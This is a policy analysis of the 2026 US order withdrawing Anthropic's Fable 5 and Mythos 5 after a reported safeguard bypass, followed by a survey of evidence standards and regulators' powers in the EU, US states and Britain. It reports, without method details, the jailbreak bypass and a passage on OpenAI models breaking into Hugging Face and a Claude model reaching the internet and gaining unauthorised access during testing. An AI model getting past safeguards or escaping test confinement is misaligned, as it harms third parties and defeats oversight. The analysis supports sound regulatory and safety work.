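The Federal Reserve helped raise the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos model, but for at least three months it could not use the model to look for flaws in its own systems. On July 15 its new chair, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate that he was still asking for access, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," Warsh said. In April, the Treasury had sought access only after warning the banks (Semafor).

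Neither the Fed nor Anthropic explained the delay to CNBC. Anthropic was sharing the model through Project Glasswing, a programme that let selected organisations find and fix flaws in their own software. It began with about 50 organisations and added more than 150 in June. The government reviewed at least some of the additions, so the decision may not have been Anthropic's alone.

A political dispute may have helped keep the Fed waiting, though nobody has shown that it was the cause. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration then labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and told federal agencies to stop using its models.

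British banks had not arranged access to Mythos by the end of May either, according to Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England (GARP). A bank can install updates and test its backups without Mythos, but it can't learn what Mythos would find in the bank's software. Restricting access to the model protected the public, but it also made the warning less useful to some of the institutions that needed it.

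### From Amazon's report to the order

By June the government already distrusted Anthropic's judgment about who should have the model. Officials had approved the company's list of 111 trusted organisations, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company soon after officials asked, according to a source close to it. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

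Anthropic had told the government several times when it would release Fable 5, the public version of the new model, and officials did not object, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. He also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

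| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 11 | Jassy tells Bessent about the bypass |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to an Anthropic source |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's order reaches Anthropic |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline worldwide |
| June 15 | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
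| June 23 | A customer sues to overturn the order |
| June 26 | The department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department withdraws the order |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |

The Trump administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on June 12. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks said the government then issued the order "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware). Officials also told reporters that they had spent hours asking for cooperation. Anthropic's side says the 90-minute deadline came with no earlier warning of a national security threat and no details of one. Both sides agree that Anthropic kept the models online until the order arrived.

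### What did the government say the danger was?

The order cited a danger but gave no evidence for it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to a Reuters report on the letter carried in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg, which also obtained a copy, reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary (News Times (2026)).

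Officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past Fable's safeguards, foreign adversaries could too (CyberScoop). Sacks said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable. Another official told Axios that the model should stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, which might take a few weeks (Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*).

Semafor also reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, writes that it was unclear what evidence supported the suspicion, and that Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company. The suspicion is therefore a poor basis for judging the order unless the government publishes evidence for it.

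In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models (S&P Global, 2026). His answer does not establish what CAISI had found by June 12. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said the law did not require such a review.

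### Did the bypass reach anything dangerous?

The government and Anthropic were partly arguing about different things. Officials worried about the underlying model, which everyone agreed was very good at hacking, and they saw any hole in the safeguards as a possible route to it. Anthropic focused on what the Amazon researchers had got out of Fable 5, which it considered ordinary. Settling the dispute required finding out whether the same method would also unlock the abilities that set Mythos apart, such as combining several flaws into a complete attack.

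Anthropic said the weaker models that matched Fable 5's results in its own tests included Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. This is a particular problem for an order aimed at foreign intelligence services, since a Chinese service could presumably have used a Chinese model for the same job.

Anthropic had a great deal at stake, since it was valued at $965 billion and planned to sell shares to the public, but some outside experts agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. Kahn (2026) reports in *Fortune* that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. The signatories said that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that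 taking them from defenders without a good reason was dangerous.

Moussouris and the signatories provide useful support, but Anthropic had chosen her to review the report, and many of the signatories belonged to a profession that relies on such tools. Officials did not accept her as neutral. One unnamed source told Axios that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". Neither side had named a reviewer the other trusted, and the industry had no agreed scale for how serious a bypass was.

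CAISI was the obvious candidate for that role. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that had prompted the order, though strong safeguards can still have a narrow weakness. A published report from CAISI would be much better evidence than Anthropic's account.

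Anthropic also said that thousands of hours of testing before the release, some of it by the US and British governments, had found no universal jailbreak. As of June 30, the company still knew of none. This makes it less likely that the Amazon method was the first sign of something much worse, though failed attempts to find a universal jailbreak cannot rule that out.

The company added a new classifier that, by the company's own measurement, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Moussouris had said that no meaningful fix was possible and that any attempt would make the model less useful for defence. She seems to have been wrong about the fix but right about the loss of usefulness, because the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

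### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The licence requirement also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, because American law treats giving them controlled technology as a "deemed export" to their home country. As a result, Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access.

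The letter relied on a rule about military intelligence users and on a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the power to impose these temporary controls before. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but says that using this worry to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, is unprecedented.

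The larger legal problem is that customers never receive the model. They send questions to the company's servers, where the model stays, and get answers back. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the export control bureau advised that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

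The government could reply that access to a model might amount to handing over the technology, because someone who collects enough of the model's answers can use them to train a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this argument because the rules do not count giving a foreign national a finished program as a deemed export, even though skilled people can work backwards from the program to something like its source code. Rozenshtein suggests that dangerous answers might count as controlled technology, and considers the legal basis plausible. But a ban on all foreign use would then depend on Anthropic's filters being inadequate, which was the fact in dispute. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

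Legion Legaltech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. The government withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never decide the question. As with Denmark's mink cull, officials could have checked their legal powers without knowing whether the evidence would be confirmed.

### What did the order cost?

The damage was limited because Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and because Anthropic's older models stayed online. Still, Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. Partners lost Mythos 5, which they were using to protect their networks, though some American organisations got it back two weeks later. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss also weakened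 the cyber capabilities of American allies.

The order also made foreign governments less willing to rely on American AI. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. The order's effect on such views is hard to measure, and some European politicians wanted their own AI industry long before June. But customers did not regain confidence when the models were switched back on, because they now know that the government can remove a product overnight with a private letter.

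Anthropic made several promises before the government lifted the order. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI* (2026), Lutnick's final letter said the company would look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Most of these promises go well beyond fixing one bypass. The two sides negotiated in private, so other companies can't tell from the outcome what would lead the government to restrict or restore their own models.

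### Premature, badly designed or defensible?

The order was premature because the finding behind it turned out to be true but, as far as anyone outside the government can tell, unimportant. It was not necessarily unreasonable given what officials knew at the time. The report came from Amazon, one of the world's largest cloud companies, which had a financial interest in Anthropic's success. Anthropic itself had said that the underlying model's hacking skills were too dangerous for general release. Officials also could not be sure that the Amazon researchers had found the worst that the method could do.

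A rough calculation shows why a short hold would have been easier to defend. Suppose officials thought there was a 15% chance that the bypass could unlock something seriously dangerous, and that missing such a danger would be nine times as bad as a mistaken restriction. A restriction is then justified if the chance of danger is above 10%, which it is. Now suppose testers try the demonstrated tasks on weaker models, which would match Fable 5 in 95% of cases where the bypass was trivial and in 30% of cases where it could lead to something dangerous. A match would lower the probability of serious danger to about 5%, which is below the threshold, so officials should lift the restriction.

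Those numbers are invented, but officials could have made the real comparison quickly. Anthropic was already telling them on June 12 that other models could do the same. Officials had no reason to take the company's word, but CAISI already tested models under an agreement with Anthropic and could probably have checked the claim over a weekend. If the disruption grew steadily with time, a three-day hold would have avoided more than four-fifths of it.

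Anthropic shares some of the blame. It was judging its own product, and it could have taken Fable 5 down for a few days while someone else checked the report. An unnamed source told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. But press accounts say officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts think no developer can provide.

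The order's design is much harder to defend than the decision to act. A bypass works equally well for American and foreign criminals, yet the order restricted only foreigners. In practice, it became a general recall because Anthropic could not check users' nationalities. If the government wanted a general recall, as Transformer suspects, export law was a poor way to get one. The government also had no need to cut off British hospitals if it mainly feared Chinese or Russian spies.

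The order also covered Mythos 5, although Amazon's report was about the safeguards on Fable 5. Officials may have had other reasons to include it, such as doubts about some of Anthropic's foreign partners, but a narrower order could have dealt with those. The order also excluded Anthropic's foreign employees, which may have kept some of the people best able to fix the problem from working on it. The government exempted these employees two weeks later.

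The order applied "until further notice" and set no condition for ending it. The Atlantic Council proposes that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence. That is a sensible limit, but it would not have shortened this order, which lasted 18 days. Requiring an independent test within a few days would have made more difference.

The order may also make people less willing to report the early findings that regulators have to act on. Amazon's researchers tested a partner's model and told the developer what they had found, and within days the government had forced the model off the market. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warned that AI companies may now tell the government less about their models. South African scientists faced a similar penalty when other countries responded to their report of Omicron with travel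 bans.

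## How much evidence should be required before AI is regulated?

Governments need very little evidence of danger to justify making AI companies report what they know, but much more to ban or recall a model. Most people in this debate accept some version of that view. They disagree about how much evidence a costly rule requires and whether the evidence so far is enough.

### The case for strong evidence first

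The dispute predates the order against Fable 5. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm if their models cost over $100 million to train. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote in a letter published that August that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also objected that the bill would hold companies to testing standards that nobody had written yet. Another letter from the House Science Committee Democrats recommended controlling the physical tools that people need to make weapons. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* complained that the bill wrote the precautionary principle into law.

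Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. Newsom (2024) wrote in his veto message that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but also that the state must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He thought the bill covered too much, but also too little, since a small specialised model might be as dangerous as an expensive one. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, rejected the suggestion that it lacked evidence, and complained in a California State Senate press release that Newsom faulted it both for going too far and for not going far enough.

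Five days before the veto, 17 researchers published the best-known case for requiring strong evidence before regulating AI, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argued that before governments adopt "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk "should meet a high evidentiary standard", but did not specify the standard or which policies counted as highly committal. They also said that researchers should measure marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines.

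How much risk a new model appears to add depends on what regulators compare it with. If they compare each model only with the one before it, a series of small increases in capability may never count as a significant added risk. Comparing models with a search engine avoids that problem, but it can exaggerate the benefit of restricting one model when many others offer the same help.

Arvind Narayanan, who signed the article, and Sayash Kapoor, another Princeton computer scientist, make a more basic objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that nobody can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from the many that have happened, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules, but AI risk has neither a comparable record nor an exact model. Forecasters' estimates often differ by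 orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and should prefer policies that help even if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

This is a serious problem for any threshold calculation in which the decision changes within the plausible range. But a government that allows a release is also judging the risk, even if it never writes down a number. The objection is much stronger for human extinction than for hacking, where testers can watch a model break into a network.

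### Rules that produce evidence

Calls for "evidence-based policy" rose suddenly in 2024, and the publication *Transformer* wrote that they seemed to imply governments should ignore catastrophic risks until somebody had proved them. In February 2025, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied more fully in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, arguing that the existing evidence is biased and that waiting will not fix it.

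The available evidence can make AI look safer than it is, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. A good record can also hide a rare danger. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded, and those successes made engineers less attentive to safety warnings. Other biases can make AI look more dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, which probably favour dramatic failures.

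Casper and colleagues call a rule "substantive" if it limits what developers can do with their AI systems, and "process" if it limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules would produce the missing evidence.

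Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of this kind. For example, developers would register their most advanced models with the government, pay for independent risk assessments and report serious incidents. The law would protect whistleblowers, and courts could compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors. The researchers checked seven jurisdictions and found nine of the measures fully in place in the EU. Britain and the United States each had only one, a government AI institute.

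Lawyers warn companies that an engineer's email about a possible defect can be used against them in court, so a company may be safer if it doesn't look for dangers or write them down. Some of these measures would also weaken that incentive, by requiring every developer to document its risks and having outsiders read the documents.

The distinction explains much of the argument over SB 1047, which contained both kinds of rule. Lofgren opposed making developers liable for other people's misuse of their models, but she supported the bill's protections for whistleblowers. Newsom's complaint about cost thresholds matters much less for a process rule, because wrongly requiring a company to register a harmless model creates some unnecessary paperwork, whereas wrongly banning its release could ruin the company.

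A process rule can also act as a temporary ban. Requiring an independent risk assessment is a process rule, but it has this effect if the company can't release its model until the assessor has finished. Casper and colleagues answer complaints about the burden by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to assess risks, but this doesn't address the burden on smaller developers that can't afford an assessor.

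### Is AI like tobacco?

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for evidence about AI with earlier campaigns to delay regulation. They print three quotations that are hard to tell apart with their subjects removed, and invite readers to guess which is about AI. The first comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, the second from a 2024 letter about SB 1047, and the third from a 1990 paper against action on climate change.

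Calls for more evidence before regulating AI can sound like those once made about tobacco and climate change, but the similar wording proves little about whether they are a delaying tactic. People also asked for better evidence about hydroxychloroquine in 2020, and they were right. Tobacco and climate change are famous examples because the danger was real, so we can't use them to estimate how often a call for more evidence is just meant to delay action.

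The evidence about smoking in 1965 was also far stronger than the evidence about AI catastrophes in 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recounts that studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s and that the US Surgeon General formally did so in 1964. The tobacco companies' own research had confirmed the harm while they paid for public statements stressing uncertainty. ExxonMobil's scientists likewise predicted global warming fairly accurately while the company called such projections speculative. Nobody has shown that an AI company is hiding anything comparable.

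The California report says that it does not mean to suggest that AI companies have the same motives. Some people who commented on the draft went further, arguing that AI companies are more cooperative because they publish safety reports and let outsiders test their models. Several companies do, but a company can stop disclosing voluntarily when the news is bad. The comparison is therefore a good argument for requiring companies to share their safety research, but it gives little reason to assume that the research would reveal a catastrophe.

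Casper and colleagues also alleged that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that AI rules might affect. One was a vice president at Meta, and the others had co-founded businesses such as Databricks and Together.ai. They were right that the ties were undisclosed, since the original article listed only universities and research institutes. A note added in October 2024 said several authors had other affiliations but did not name them.

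The charge is much weaker as an objection to the article's argument. Casper and colleagues did not make it against the other 12 authors, and the article supports transparency requirements and suggests a registry of capable models, which a company trying to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to want. The group's July 2025 follow-up listed several members' company positions.

### What the two sides now agree on

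By then the two sides had moved closer together. In the follow-up, all 17 researchers and three people who had worked on the California report urged governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, to protect outside researchers from legal threats and to monitor harm after release. They also acknowledged that industries had used demands for evidence to justify inaction.

The California report, which Newsom commissioned after his veto, treats simulations, modelling and historical comparisons as evidence, alongside harm that has already happened. It notes that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode. The report recommends public disclosure, independent testing, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, but takes no position on any particular bill. California passed a transparency law, SB 53, later in 2025.

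This agreement is mostly about how to collect evidence. It leaves open what a government should do about a worrying result, and who has to prove what. In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues proposed a blueprint that would match each kind of finding to a policy response, which could help people who disagree about the future agree on a plan. But they left the responses themselves for later. Casper and colleagues complained that milestones like this were too vague for anyone to tell when researchers had met them.

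### Do companies gain by exaggerating the danger?

Tobacco companies played down the dangers of their products, but many critics suspect AI companies of exaggerating theirs. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* describes a cynical reading in which industry leaders overstate the risks so that regulators will see them as the only people who can manage those risks. Frightening claims can also advertise how powerful a product is, and rules that are expensive to follow may hurt small competitors more than large ones.

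Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met these suspicions when he called for slower AI development in September 2026. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and argued against letting the industry regulate itself. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) supported regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Conservatives were unenthusiastic too. Terry's (2026) *National Review* article, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

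If the people warning of a danger have a motive to exaggerate, that is a reason to check the warning, and outsiders often can. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, people could reasonably suspect marketing, but the UK AI Security Institute then tested the model and confirmed a real advance in hacking ability. Calling a model dangerous can also hurt its developer, as Anthropic found in June.

A company's warning about its own model is fairly credible. Officials should be more sceptical when it recommends rules for the whole industry, because it can recommend rules that it already meets. Mandatory disclosure helps in both cases, because outsiders who can see the full test results can catch exaggerations as well as cover-ups.

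### The argument over binding rules in 2026

By June 2026, Amodei had changed his view of how much regulation the evidence supports. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* had criticised that approach as far too mild for the catastrophes Amodei was predicting.

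Amodei now thinks the risks have arrived, mainly because of Mythos Preview, and wants rules like those for aircraft. Independent testers would examine powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic's (2026) framework, published alongside the essay, includes revenue and spending thresholds meant to cover very large developers. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added a proposal for speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

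The evidence for those four dangers is uneven. There is good evidence for hacking, but Amodei says only that biological risks "may soon follow", and the large laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices. Still, legislators can reasonably create a power on less evidence than officials need to use it. Under Amodei's proposal, the government could block a model only after an outside assessment of that model, so most of the proof would come at that stage.

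Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI take a similar view, which they call "radical optionality". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, summarises it as investing now in the tools that governments might need in a future crisis. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

Events in 2026 gave this view some support. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes how the White House intervened in the deployment of Mythos without specific legal authority or any set threshold. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Companies faced restrictions even without a law, and officials had to make up the rules as they went.

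Kapoor and Narayanan worry more about what such powers could lead to. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, they argue that a measure needs a stronger justification if it acts on harm that has not yet happened, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The order against Fable 5, issued a month later, did all three. The April warnings to banks restricted nobody, so they would pass this test easily.

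Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend money on resilience, such as better defences for hospitals, schools and power grids, because restrictions help for only a few months, until openly available models catch up. But hospitals need time to improve their defences, so those months could be valuable. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and admit that the US government has a poor record of investing in resilience.

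### Can one standard suit both a reporting duty and a recall?

No single probability threshold works for both recalls and reporting duties. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a danger would do 100 units of harm if it were real. A recall costs 20 units and would prevent 80 units of that harm, so it is worthwhile only if the danger is more than 25% likely to be real. A reporting duty costs 0.1 units and would prevent 5 by giving officials earlier warning, so it is worthwhile above 2%. Requiring 25% for every measure would rule out a cheap and useful reporting duty, while requiring only 2% would allow recalls that cost about 12 times as much as the harm they could be expected to prevent.

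A reporting duty has to begin before anyone has evidence about a particular model, because its purpose is to produce that evidence. It makes sense to apply the duty to every model above a certain size or level of ability. A recall affects one product, so officials should have to show that the model adds to what attackers can already do, and to have an outsider check the finding before the recall or within days of it. Legislators should set these standards in advance, because officials who can choose the standard case by case can use it to punish a company they dislike.

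The two standards also need to stay separate so that people keep reporting. If one worrying test result were enough to trigger a recall, companies would have a reason to run fewer tests.

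## What can regulators do today on early evidence?

The European Union can demand documents from an AI developer on little more than a suspicion, and in an emergency it can keep a model off the market before finishing an investigation. The US government can cut off foreign access to a model within hours, but only through export law, which Congress wrote for other purposes. California and New York rely mainly on reporting duties, and Britain relies on companies' cooperation.

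### The EU's qualified alerts

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models. Developers of the most advanced ones must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them only since August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June, did not remove those powers. Its delays apply to a different set of rules, for high-risk uses of AI (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

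Article 90 of the Act provides a formal route for early warnings. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must set out the relevant facts and its reasons, but nobody has to have repeated the finding, so a single worrying test could be enough.

The procedure is slower than that standard suggests. An alert needs votes from a majority of the panel, or 31 members. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) then gives the AI Office two weeks to decide whether to act. If the AI Office asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start only when the answer arrives. The panel can correct or withdraw an alert, and the AI Office closes any alert it decides not to act on, so a mistaken alert need not do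 lasting damage.

The panel can also seek better evidence by asking the Commission to demand documents from a developer. A third of the members must agree to the request, and the AI Office may refuse it.

### From questions to a recall

The Commission does not need an alert to send a company questions. It can then test a model itself if the answers are not enough to judge whether the company is following the rules, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. RGPD's *Article 92* sets out this testing power and requires the Commission's AI Office to consult a board of national representatives first.

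*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, allows the European Commission to request a model's weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company can't watch what the testers are doing. These rules could remove much of a developer's control over who tests its model and how.

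If the Commission is still worried, it can request that the company reduce the risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows it to request ordinary safety measures only if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The clause on recalls requires only that a recall be "necessary and appropriate", although a recall is usually much more drastic. A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

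If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can also make the offer legally binding and close the case. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle investigations by promising to change their behaviour. The Commission can reopen proceedings if the company breaks its promises, if it supplied misleading information, or if the risk changes significantly.

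### The emergency power

The July regulation lets the Commission order urgent "interim measures" against a developer before opening formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests. The Commission must first make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

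So evidence of danger is not enough by itself for the Commission to use this power. If it learned of a bypass like the one in Fable 5, it would also have to show that the developer appeared to have broken a rule, for instance by failing to assess the risk properly. The bypass alone might not show that, since testers have found ways around the safeguards of even careful companies. If a developer had done everything the Act requires and its model was still dangerous, the Commission would have to use its slower powers.

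The regulation gives companies at least 21 days to reply to preliminary findings before a fine, but it sets no minimum reply period or expiry date for interim measures. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, limits interim measures to a specified period, so the regulation could have required an expiry date too.

### What the Commission has done so far

The European Commission says technical discussions with companies remain the AI Office's "first tool of choice", and that the office may use its formal powers when those discussions are not sufficient.

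The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after gaining the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (MLex). The requests were a general check on how companies handle safety, security and training data, and did not depend on evidence against any one model.

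In the harder case, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test, and Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists some of the questions: how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since.

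In early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. This was about five months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion in July, which is slow given that nobody disputes that the break-ins happened.

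Part of the difficulty is that the Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers a model that a company is still testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the lawyers are right, the Commission's powers are weakest when early evidence usually appears and when waiting for better evidence usually does the least harm.

Staffing is another limit. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe). The think tank Pour Demain has recommended that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (Christoph). Pour Demain later joined an open letter urging the EU to go beyond information requests and use its full powers, up to fines and removal from the market. According to the letter, the strictest duties also depend on companies' own declarations,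 which the EU has little capacity to check (Uuk).

### The US government

Congress has not given any federal agency a general power to recall a dangerous AI model. An executive order can direct agencies, but it can't give them a power over companies that Congress has not granted. An executive order of June 2, 2026 required a federal framework by August. Ten days after the order, officials used export law to restrict Fable 5 without waiting for the framework.

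Export law lets the government act fast, because a licensing letter like the one about Fable 5 applies immediately. Under the rule on foreign military intelligence, officials need to find only an "unacceptable risk" that the product will reach a foreign military intelligence user. They don't have to publish their evidence or have anyone else check it. The restriction lasts until the department withdraws it. Companies also have limited recourse in court, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies.

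This power is a poor fit for many AI dangers because it restricts only foreigners. It also generally stops applying once a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, since export rules do not cover most published software.

The government's other main tool is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies and President Trump signed on September 29. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of all kinds. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

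Outside auditors could make a company's early findings more reliable, especially if they see the raw results. But these deadlines concern a company's controls in general and don't commit anyone to a particular response when a test goes badly. The government also can't enforce a voluntary promise the way it can enforce a licence requirement.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with an exceptionally large amount of computing power. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model.

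They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most early evidence would not qualify. A high score on a hacking test is not an incident, and a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face intrusion would not have met that definition because nobody was hurt.

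SB 53's whistleblower rules apply earlier. A company can't punish an employee who works on these risks for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger if the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" it exists. That standard is close to the one for an EU alert, and it protects someone who reports a worrying result before anyone has reproduced it. The state can't respond by ordering a recall under SB 53, but the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

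New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its reporting deadline is 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee it. The legislature's original version would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban. New York too will therefore learn about dangers without gaining a special power to stop a release.

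### Britain

The UK AI Security Institute has produced some of the best early evidence about AI hacking, but it can't order a recall. It also can't compel developers to hand over models for testing, so it depends on them to provide access.

Britain can warn people quickly, as the National Cyber Security Centre did on the day the GPT-6.2 Astra results came out. Officials needed no legal finding to do that, and they can revise the advice whenever the evidence changes. Warnings work well when potential victims can protect themselves by installing updates, but would work badly if the danger came from one company's model and the company refused to fix it.

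The lack of power may have one advantage, since companies might be less willing to share an unreleased model with an institute that could ban it. But the EU can now demand access, so it should soon become clearer how much testing depends on companies' goodwill.

### Thresholds that a company can meet by expectation

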